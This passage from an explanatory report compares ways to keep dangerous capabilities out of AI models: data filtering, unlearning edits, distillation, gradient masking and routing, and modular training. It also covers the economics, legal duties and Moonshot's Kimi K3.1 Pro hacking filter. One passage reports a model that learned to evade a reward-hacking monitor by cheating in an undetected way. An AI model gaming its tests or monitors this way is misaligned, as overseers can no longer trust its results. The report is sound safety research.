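O'Brien and colleagues had also hoped to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology. Earlier work at Anthropic had changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents, so a model full of wrong facts might be slower to learn the right ones. Claude wrote two versions of the false papers. In the subtle version, it replaced figures and the names of organisms and genes, and sometimes made up words. One sample described a bacterium called "Bacillus anthraxy" that reproduced by budding. In the blatant version, it filled the papers with misplaced school biology about the parts of a cell.

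In the fine-tuning tests, neither version clearly improved on filtering alone. The researchers suspect this was partly because Claude rewrote each paper separately. One paper's false account of a virus could contradict the next, so the model had no consistent falsehood to learn. A set of documents that all gave the same false account might work better.

They tried a similar idea against harmful requests, using Maini and colleagues' models. Claude rewrote compliant answers so the instructions sounded plausible but wouldn't work, and they fine-tuned the models on the rewritten answers. This too was largely ineffective.

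Combining filtering and editing during pretraining has protected models against fine-tuning better than filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi trained on filtered text but set aside some of the medical documents they had removed. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on those documents. At 1.03 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to make the model match an unfiltered one, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. RMU had added far less protection with the same amount of medical text.

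The repeated steps hurt performance on biology somewhat, though less than RMU did. The advantage over filtering was threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is still a small amount of text for an attacker to collect. The method also has to run during pretraining, so it can't help a developer whose model is already trained.

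## Can more computing make removal last without perfect filtering?

Some methods take more computing than a quick edit but either take less than retraining or rely less on accurate labels. Even recent quick edits wear off under further training. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) compared several edits after bringing every model's WMDP score to about 40%. The paper's own method generally lasted longest under strong attacks, but a short round of training on the removed subject still raised the model's score substantially.

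### Distilling an edited model

An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why edits are so easy to undo. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove its Korean ability. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model on the English text alone, as if a perfect filter had removed the Korean.

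They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to make the same predictions as the English-only one, on both languages, until the two models behaved almost identically. No edit could do much better if judged only by the model's output. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster, because its weights still contained something useful for Korean that didn't show in its predictions. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to make the same predictions, was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only model.

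Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the predictions of another, the teacher. For each token, the student's loss is

$$D = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to $v$ as the next token. If the teacher gives three possible tokens 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.18. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

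This suggests that distillation could make an edit last. An edited teacher may still have knowledge of Korean in its weights, but distillation copies only its predictions. A student with random weights has no knowledge of Korean, and it can match the edited teacher's poor predictions in Korean without learning the language.

Lee and colleagues tested this with RMU and two other edits. One combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other, MaxEnt, trains the model to give all tokens equal probability on text from the forget set. The team also added a second task, removing multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction. In both tasks, the students were slower to relearn than their edited teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

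Distillation can't make up for a poor edit. RMU did worst in arithmetic, where the edit had gone badly. The RMU-edited teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt.

### Damaging the weights by a chosen amount

A student that starts from random weights needs a full training run. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher. The developer edits the model, damages a copy of the result, and trains the copy to imitate the undamaged version. The damage follows the formula

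$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight. With $\alpha = 0$, the copy is simply the edited model, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it is a new model with random weights.

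The student trains until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. More damage takes longer to repair but leaves less of the hidden capability. By adjusting the damage, a developer can choose almost any point between a quick edit and a new training run. In the Korean task, using about 30% of the computing needed for retraining achieved roughly half of the extra durability that perfect filtering has over the edit.

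At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, or about 200,000 of the two billion tokens in the Korean task. Lee and colleagues showed this only for the Korean and arithmetic tasks.

UNDO probably saves less computing than it appears to, because the 60–80% is a share of training steps, and in each distillation step the teacher also has to process the text. By the usual estimates, this adds about a third to the arithmetic, so UNDO would use 80–107% as many operations as retraining. Its main advantage would then be that it needs so few labels.

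Results on a more realistic task were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Google's Gemma 2 2B to remove the biology and computer security knowledge that WMDP tests. UNDO made the edits more durable, but the model's score on the general test MMLU fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as it was originally trained on.

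UNDO requires less extra computing when a developer already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, as many do to make their models cheaper to run. The developer can edit the large model before distilling it, and the edit is then almost the only extra computing needed.

### Is this filtering by another name?

One objection to UNDO is that it filters the data indirectly. An edited teacher may predict nonsense on the forbidden subject and behave normally on everything else. Training a student model to imitate it would then be much like skipping the text a classifier flags as forbidden. Needing few labels isn't a clear advantage either, because a filter's classifier can also learn from a small labelled sample and then label the rest.

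The researchers reply that a student learns from the teacher's predictions and not directly from the text. Suppose a company has two data centres, one in a secret location and one in a public location, and a filter removes every sentence about the secret one. An unedited teacher given the words "The company's data centre is in" still assigns some probability to both places, so the student can learn both. In an early trial with children's stories, filtering the text and then distilling from an unedited teacher didn't work, although it was more effective in the language task. Editing the teacher changes its predictions, and the developer can test the edited teacher, and redo the edit if necessary, before starting distillation.

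This is a good argument against distilling an unedited teacher on filtered text. It is weaker against ordinary training on filtered text, which has no teacher to reveal anything. An edited teacher may also reveal the secret location if the edit doesn't affect that sentence. In another small trial, the researchers edited a teacher so that it wouldn't tell stories about trees, and the student still quickly relearned to tell them.

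Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from output that seems unrelated to them, gives another reason for caution. Earlier work had suggested that this might happen only when both models start from the same weights, which would make a student with random weights fairly safe. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a student can acquire a teacher's preferences even when the two models differ in starting weights, training data, size and design. These teachers had been fine-tuned to have the preferences, whereas UNDO's teacher has been edited to hide a capability, so the result doesn't show that UNDO fails. Still, a developer should test the student for the removed capability instead of assuming that it is gone.

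### Reserving weights for the unwanted subject

A developer who hasn't started training can try to confine the unwanted knowledge to a small part of the model, then delete that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea. The method controls which weights learn from which text by changing the gradient, the numbers that determine how far and in which direction each weight moves. The original version worked even when many unwanted documents were unlabeled, but it hurt the model's other abilities more than filtering did.

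Selective gradient masking, a later version by Shilov and colleagues, does less harm to those abilities. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other neurons in each layer for biology. The training then depended on the label of each article:

- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the predictions, but only the reserved weights change.
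- On a small sample of articles labelled as other subjects, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, the whole model trains as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

The method tolerates missed documents because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, they contribute most to predictions about biology, so an unlabelled biology article also changes mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues found evidence of this in their bilingual model of children's stories, from which they were trying to remove Spanish. They switched off all masking and measured how strongly each text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mostly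 changed the others.

To measure how much knowledge still got into the general weights, they deliberately left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%$$

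With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is probably easier to isolate than one branch of biology, because it has many words that English lacks. The documents with missing labels were also chosen at random. A real classifier tends to miss documents that look different from its examples, and the reserved weights may not absorb those as well.

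The Wikipedia experiment was more realistic because the labels came from Wikipedia's own classifier. Shilov and colleagues express each loss as a compute penalty. A 30% penalty means an unfiltered model would reach the same loss with 30% less training compute.

| Method | Biology (%) | Medicine, chemistry and environment (%) | General subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
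| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5–6 |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter. It kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, which had left those articles out, but much less than the weak filter. Masking's penalty on general subjects was 6% by the main estimate and 5% in a more detailed breakdown. The filtered models have negative penalties because the training time saved on biology went to other articles, so masking's penalty relative to the filters was more than 6%.

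Masking was as durable as strict filtering. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to bring the masked model back to the unfiltered model's loss, seven times as many as for RMU. The masked model started out slightly worse at general subjects, which could have slowed its relearning. To account for this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's general loss. In this comparison, the masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, then followed the same course. Masking may therefore have removed some of the knowledge only superficially, but most of it was as hard to restore as after weak filtering.

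### Modules that can stay or go

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, GRAM, which adds a separate group of neurons, or module, for each sensitive subject. The developer can delete a module from the public version and keep it for trusted users. Masking is less suited to this use because, with the settings that removed biology best, the model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%.

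Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, which would take 16 runs with filtering. The general weights also learned from the sensitive text about half the time, so the separation was looser than in masking. Removing a module still worked about as well as filtering when every document had a correct label.

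When half the labels were missing, GRAM worked better than filtering. With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85%. Both predicted the text too well to be called ignorant of the subjects, though any model can predict virology papers partly by knowing how English and scientific papers work.

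Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind their unfiltered counterparts on removed subjects, although they predicted those subjects better than smaller models did. The attacks used only about half a million tokens for each subject, so they don't show how well GRAM would resist a persistent attacker. The researchers also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

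### Training against the removed documents

DETER is the combination of filtering and gradient ascent that Glarou and Jaggi published in November 2026. A classifier scores every document for medical content, and the developer makes two cuts:

- The filter removes the highest-scoring documents until they make up 20% of the text. In a test, this caught 99% of medical documents, but only 45% of what it removed was medical.
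- The suppression set is the top 5% of the text. In the same test, 94% of these documents were medical, though they included only about half of all medical documents.

The second cut is stricter because an error there does more harm. If the filter removes a biology article by mistake, the model is never trained on it. But if the article is also in the suppression set, the model is trained to predict it badly.

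Training includes one step of gradient ascent on the suppression set after every 50 ordinary steps, with a step size three to five times the ordinary size. The largest model gets roughly 1,250 suppression steps among 63,000 ordinary ones. The suppression steps increase the computing needed for training by about 2% and the memory by a third to a half.

The ordinary steps in between can repair the damage that gradient ascent does to other abilities. At 521 million parameters, suppression during training increased the fine-tuning needed to undo the removal more than 13-fold, while gradient ascent after training increased it by 6%. Glarou and Jaggi don't yet know why the timing makes such a large difference.

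DETER also needs the optimiser to keep two running records of past gradients, one for ordinary training and one for suppression, instead of the usual single record. When the two shared a record in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on medical papers was 10.99 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 with separate records. Nearly all the extra loss disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, so the apparently stronger removal did not last. Sharing a record also raised the loss on biology to 25.60 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.57 with separate records.

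The table shows how much medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers, as a multiple of the amount needed after document filtering alone.

| Parameters | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 1.5 | 1.4 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 2.2 | 1.5 | 20.4 |

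The 20-fold gain is over document filtering. Over token filtering, DETER's advantage in the largest model was about ninefold. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, the DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no worse than the token-filtered one. They trained each model only once and used weaker suppression for the largest, so the growth in DETER's advantage with model size is encouraging but not established.

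The damage was mostly to knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. In the smallest model, the loss on correct answers to biology questions rose by 0.52 more than with document filtering, so the model gave a typical answer token about 59% of the probability that the filtered model did. In the largest model, the difference was 0.15, or about 86% of the probability, perhaps partly because the suppression was weaker. Token filtering did more damage to biology at that size. General text was hardly affected.

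### What a developer has to know in advance

These methods make different demands on a developer before training begins.

| Method | Needed before training | Can it be used on a finished model? | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick edit | Nothing | Yes | Often minutes or hours |
| UNDO | Nothing | Yes | Up to 60–80% of the steps of a new run |
| Selective gradient masking | The subject, labelled examples in the training data and reserved weights | No | About 6% |
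| DETER | The subject, a filter and a suppression set | No | About 2%, plus the filter |
| Filtering and retraining | The subject and a filter, before the new run | No, it produces a new model | A full training run, plus the filter |

UNDO is the only one of the three newer methods that can help a developer who discovers a danger after training. Using it on a model like the one O'Brien and colleagues trained would take 60–80% of a training run, or 9,400 to 12,500 GPU-hours, not counting the teacher's share. The developer also needs a large amount of general text for the repair. The company that trained the model will usually have this text, but someone who only downloaded the weights may not.

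Glarou and Jaggi also tested DETER with suppression starting after 60% of pretraining but the same total number of suppression steps. In a 521-million-parameter model whose data had been filtered from the start, the late start made removal slightly more durable, with a 16-fold gain instead of 13.5-fold, but did more damage to biology. At their smallest model size, late suppression also made an unfiltered model harder to fine-tune on medicine, though the trade-off with general performance was worse. A developer who recognises a danger partway through training may therefore still benefit from suppression, whereas Rathi and Radford found that filtering lost most of its effect when it began late.

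Gradient routing can also work after pretraining, but only on what the model learns from then on. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it against reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score by cheating. They froze a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters and added two small sets of new weights, one to keep and one to delete. The model then practised arithmetic puzzles in which it had to write a solution and a test of it. A monitor could detect only one kind of cheating, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

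When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model learned to cheat by removing a rule from the test instead, and did so in about 26% of its attempts. With routing, flagged attempts changed only the weights due for deletion. After the researchers deleted those weights, the model hardly cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before the training. Routing works only if the new weights are in place while the model learns the behaviour, so it can't remove dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining.

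## Do cheap edits weaken the reasons to curate data?

Developers have to pay for data filtering before they know whether a model will cause trouble, but they can put off paying for an edit until it does. Cheap edits could therefore encourage them to train on everything and deal with problems later. The drawback is that many edits are less thorough than filtering and hide a capability more than they remove it. A developer who skipped filtering can then get a deeper removal only by paying for much of a new training run.

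Nobody seems to have studied directly whether cheap edits weaken developers' reasons to curate data. A study would need to establish how much harmful material developers filter out, which they rarely publish, and how much they would filter out if editing were expensive. The worry is therefore an inference from economic models and a few decisions that developers have made public.

### Selling first and fixing later

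Software companies have long faced a similar choice. They can look for more bugs before they release a program, or release it sooner and fix it with patches. *Sell First, Fix Later*, a 2006 paper by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models this choice for a company without competitors.

The result depends on how the cost of a repair per customer changes as the number of customers grows. A patch that costs $1 million to write costs $1,000 per customer with a thousand customers but ten cents with ten million, because copying it costs almost nothing. A carmaker replacing a $50 part pays $50 per car, however many cars it has sold. A software company that expects a large market therefore has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it later. In the model, market size has no such effect on the quality of physical goods. At comparable costs, the software company also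 releases a buggier product than a maker of physical goods would, and spends more on support afterwards.

The developer of a closed-weight model also has to edit only one set of weights, and every user gets the new version the next time they use the service.

So far, the model supports the worry. But in the model, the software company also releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because customers benefit from having the product sooner and the company can't charge them for the whole benefit. Whether taking less care before release is a mistake therefore depends on how well the later repair works and who suffers in the meantime.

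In a 2003 working version of the paper, Arora and colleagues added a competitor to their analysis. The company whose product was worth more to customers always released it earlier than a monopoly would. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support. AI developers also compete over release dates, so competition may push them towards repairing models after release.

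*Patching the Cloud* extends this line of research to software that the seller runs on its own computers, as the developers of closed models do. In the paper's economic model, such a seller bears more of the cost of defects than a seller whose customers run the software themselves, but it releases the software earlier and with more defects. It also repairs a smaller share of the defects and still makes a larger profit. So a company that pays for more of the damage doesn't necessarily take more care before release.

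### Why a model is harder to patch

Most customers want a software patch because the bug harms them. But an edit to an AI model often removes something that some users want. Someone who downloaded an image generator to make fake nudes has no reason to replace it with a version that can't make them. The developer of an open model can't make users switch, as the surviving copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 show, so it can't count on fixing the model after release.

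Patches also vary in how much they repair. *Incentivizing Deep Fixes* describes a shallow fix as one that suppresses the symptoms of a bug, so that other bugs with the same root cause may soon appear. An edit is shallow if it stops a model from responding to a painter's name but leaves its ability to paint in that painter's style. The paper proposes paying programmers for a fix in instalments. If someone else contributes a deeper fix, the first programmer's payments stop and the remaining money goes to the second. A developer could pay for model edits in the same way, stopping payments for an edit when another researcher's edit survives attacks that undo it. This would reward durability, which a release-day test doesn't measure.

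Buggy software mostly harms its buyers, who can switch to another supplier. But the people shown in fake nude images, or the victims of a biological attack, are usually not the model developer's customers. A developer that ignores harm to strangers will take too little care whether or not it can edit its models cheaply.

### A model of the choice

A small calculation can separate the effect of cheap edits from the effect of ignoring harm to others. Its figures are invented except for the cost of filtering, which is close to the earlier estimate for a larger language model.

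- Filtering costs $F$ = $0.3 million.
- The filter also removes some useful abilities, which costs the developer $U$ = $2 million in lost sales.
- Without a filter, the chance of trouble is $p$ = 20%. The filter eliminates a share $q$ = 80% of that chance, which leaves 4%.
- Trouble does $H$ = $100 million of harm. The developer bears a share $s$ = 30% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers, for instance.
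- An edit costs $E$ = $0.1 million and prevents a share $r$ of the harm. This share is lower if much of the harm happens before the edit is ready.

If the developer can't edit the model, trouble costs it $sH$ = $30 million. If it can, trouble costs $E + (1 - r)sH$. Filtering is therefore worthwhile for the developer when

$$F + U < q\,p\,[E + (1 - r)\,sH]$$

The left-hand side is the cost of filtering, here $2.3 million. The right-hand side is the average loss that the filter prevents. If no edit is available, this is 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = $4.8 million, so the developer filters. With an edit that prevents 70% of the harm, the loss in the bracket falls to 0.1 + 0.3 × 30 = $9.1 million. The right-hand side is then only $1.5 million, so the developer does not filter.

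For society as a whole, all of the $100 million counts. The table compares the two values of the filter.

| Share of harm the edit prevents | Value of the filter to the developer ($ million) | Value of the filter to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit available | 4.8 | 16.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 8.0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 1.6 |

A cheap edit does the most damage to incentives when it prevents between about 52% and 86% of the harm. In that range, the developer no longer filters the data, even though filtering would still be worth $2.3 million to society. If the edit prevents only 50% of the harm, the developer still filters, and if it prevents 90%, filtering isn't worth $2.3 million even to society.

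The developer also has to guess how well the edit will work. Suppose it expects the edit to prevent 90% of the harm, skips the filter, and finds that the edit prevents only 20%. Its expected loss is 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.8 × 30) = $4.8 million. With the filter, the expected loss would have been $3.3 million, including the cost of filtering. So overestimating an edit can hurt even a developer who cares only about its own profits. This mistake is easy to make because an edited model can do well on the usual tests at release and still regain the harmful capability after a little fine-tuning.

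For an open-weight model, an edit after release prevents almost none of the harm, since people who intend to misuse the model can keep the old version. The value of the filter returns to $4.8 million, so the developer filters. But if the developer bears only 10% of the harm, the filter is worth $1.6 million to it, and it won't filter even though no edit is available. Cheap edits don't cause that decision, so making editing more expensive wouldn't change it.

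The developer of a closed model may bear more of the harm, because victims and regulators know whom to hold responsible. If it bears 50% of the harm and an edit prevents 90%, the filter is worth $0.8 million to it, much less than to the open developer that bears 30%. This resembles the result in *Patching the Cloud*, although the economics may differ. By this calculation, cheap edits weaken the case for filtering mainly in closed models.

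### The cost of lost abilities

In this example, most of the cost of filtering is the sales lost because the model loses useful abilities. If an edit prevents 70% of the harm, the developer wouldn't use the filter even if running it were free, because the lost sales alone would exceed the filter's value. If the lost sales fell from $2 million to $1 million, the developer would pay for the filter.

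The experiments also suggest that running a filter is rarely the main obstacle to curating data. O'Brien and colleagues' filter added less than 1% to training compute. Stability AI loosened its filter between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 because users were getting worse pictures of people, not because models had become easy to edit. Image filters can still take a lot of compute, as Creţu and colleagues found with the best methods for detecting children.

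For language models, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss of harmless abilities at the setting they chose. But they used standard tests on a medium-sized model, and those tests might miss losses that would affect a company whose customers include virologists.

The same researchers justify filtering by saying that harmful information is difficult to remove after pretraining, since existing methods can fail to eliminate it or can damage other abilities. In terms of the formula, they expected $r$ to be low, so they tried to keep the information out of the model. This reason would weaken if edits became more reliable, or if developers merely came to believe they had.

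A developer can also reduce the loss by filtering the public model's training data and giving registered scientists a copy that is also trained on the removed material. If those scientists account for nine-tenths of the lost sales, $U$ falls to $0.2 million. Filtering then pays unless an edit prevents about 90% or more of the harm. This estimate ignores the cost of the extra training and of checking who the scientists are.

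For closed models, monitoring may do more than editing to weaken the case for filtering training data. A model with web search can look up what the filter removed, so the developer needs a way to stop it from using that information to help an attacker, such as a monitor that checks its answers. The monitor would also catch answers based on what the model learned in training, so the filter adds less protection. The filter still helps if the monitor fails or someone steals the weights.

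The calculation also leaves out a way filtering can benefit developers. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing their weights. A filter may make a developer more willing to release a model it would otherwise have kept closed. That is reasonable if the filter keeps harmful capabilities out of the model, but a weak filter could give the developer the same false confidence as a weak edit.

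The institute's own experiment shows the risk. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences rather than text. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but largely kept their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model (3 billion parameters).

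### Duties that concern the data

Some reasons to curate data don't depend on what the finished model can do. In many countries, it is a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material. The LAION-5B dataset contained links and captions, but a developer who downloaded the linked pictures could end up with illegal copies. Editing the model to stop it from producing such pictures doesn't delete the files from the developer's storage.

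LAION removed abuse material from LAION-5B and published the cleaned index as Re-LAION-5B. According to Creţu and colleagues, the removal combined keyword searches with digital fingerprints of known images. Fingerprints can't identify an abuse image that no investigator has seen, so even careful cleaning may leave some behind. Cleaning the index also doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

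Copyright claims can concern either the data or the model. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books the company had bought was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files. Editing Claude so that it never quoted the books would not have resolved the piracy claim, which was about how the company had obtained and kept them.

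An edit may help more when the legal claim is about what the model has memorised. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German organisation that collects royalties for musicians. The court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights counted as copies. If higher courts accept this view, an edit that only stops a model from reciting the lyrics may not be enough, because the copy could still be in the weights. The developer would need evidence that the edit had removed it.

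European privacy law raises a similar problem. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, given the means people are reasonably likely to use. The board also said regulators could order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or even the model itself. An edit could help a developer meet the test for anonymity, but probably not if a few minutes of fine-tuning brought the data back.

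The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has already required companies to delete models. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with face-recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

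An order like this makes editing useless as a remedy, because the company loses the whole model. Replacing a large language model would mean paying for another training run, so the developer has a strong reason to check the data first. However, both cases involved specialised systems whose link to the unlawful data was fairly clear. A regulator's response is harder to predict for a model trained on trillions of words, only a few of which were used unlawfully.

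The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter commits them to respecting machine-readable instructions, such as a website's robots.txt file, that tell automated programs not to collect its content. A developer who collects the content anyway can't meet that commitment by editing the model later. Developers also use the code's documentation form to report what methods, if any, they used to detect unsuitable data, including child sexual abuse material.

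The Code is more flexible about dangerous capabilities. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, lists filtering as one example of a safeguard, alongside monitoring outputs and training a model to refuse, but doesn't require any particular one. Under the Code, safeguards should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, and developers should take into account how they release the model. For open-weight models, this favors filtering over an edit that fine-tuning can quickly undo.

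Legal duties therefore remain a reason to curate some training data even when edits are cheap. They cover abuse images, pirated books and personal records. They don't usually cover a virology paper, which a developer may lawfully own even if it would make a model more dangerous. The incentive to leave out material like that still depends mostly on the expected harm and on what the developer would lose by excluding it.

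### What developers disclose

The largest developers all say they filter data, but few say how much. OpenAI reports in its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss that it removed harmful material from the pretraining data, in particular dangerous biological knowledge, with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. Google describes filters for child sexual abuse material and certain personal information in its model card for Gemma 3, another open-weight model from 2025. Meta said when it released Llama 4 that year that it used data filtering and other measures to make the model safer, but it gave no details. Chen and colleagues describe Anthropic's experiment in much more detail, but they don't say whether the company sells models trained on filtered data.

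OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's training data even though it could edit or withdraw the closed model, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the worry that easy edits discourage curation. It could then reuse the filters for an open model with little extra work. Stability AI also kept filtering after researchers had published fast ways to erase concepts. The 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 reports that the developers used automatic detectors to remove sexual content before training.

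These cases show that developers still filter data despite cheap edits, but they might use weaker filters than they otherwise would. That would be hard to notice from outside. Creţu and colleagues point out that policymakers and researchers have no agreed definition of data filtering. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it filters data without having removed much of the capability. When OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies made the child-safety pledges mentioned earlier, nobody had tested whether filtering out children would prevent a model from producing abuse images.

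### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed material related to hacking from the training data. It made this choice while planning to publish the model's weights, which can now be downloaded from its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face.

The filtering began partway through training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a pretrained model. Moonshot did this largely through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for successful attempts at tasks. K3.1 Pro therefore presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining.

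Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model becoming better at finding and exploiting security flaws as post-training continued. The company traced this to security-related text in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code, with the program's usual protections switched on. The targets included Node.js, which runs many web services, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

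The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score as 33.3%. Further training without filtering therefore raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and filtering removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker could still expect the model to succeed at about four in five tasks.

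The small effect is plausible, because writing an exploit depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, run tests and correct its mistakes can use those abilities to attack a program or to repair it. Removing more of them would have made K3.1 Pro less useful for its main purpose. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot doesn't say how the filtering affected that score, so we know how much hacking ability the filtering removed but not how much useful ability.

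Moonshot's goal was also modest. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company wanted to avoid publishing a model better at hacking than any that already existed. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that seldom get a security review. Because Moonshot's standard is relative to existing models, a developer who follows it needs to filter less as closed models improve, even if its open models become more dangerous.

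A later test suggests how much ability remained. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI did not test an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro, so the results don't measure the effect of the filter. They support Moonshot's claim to be some months behind the leading closed models.

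Moonshot's choice is consistent with the prediction that developers of open models have more reason to filter. Moonshot also couldn't rely on refusals. In an earlier evaluation by US and British government testers, published by NIST (the US standards agency), K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

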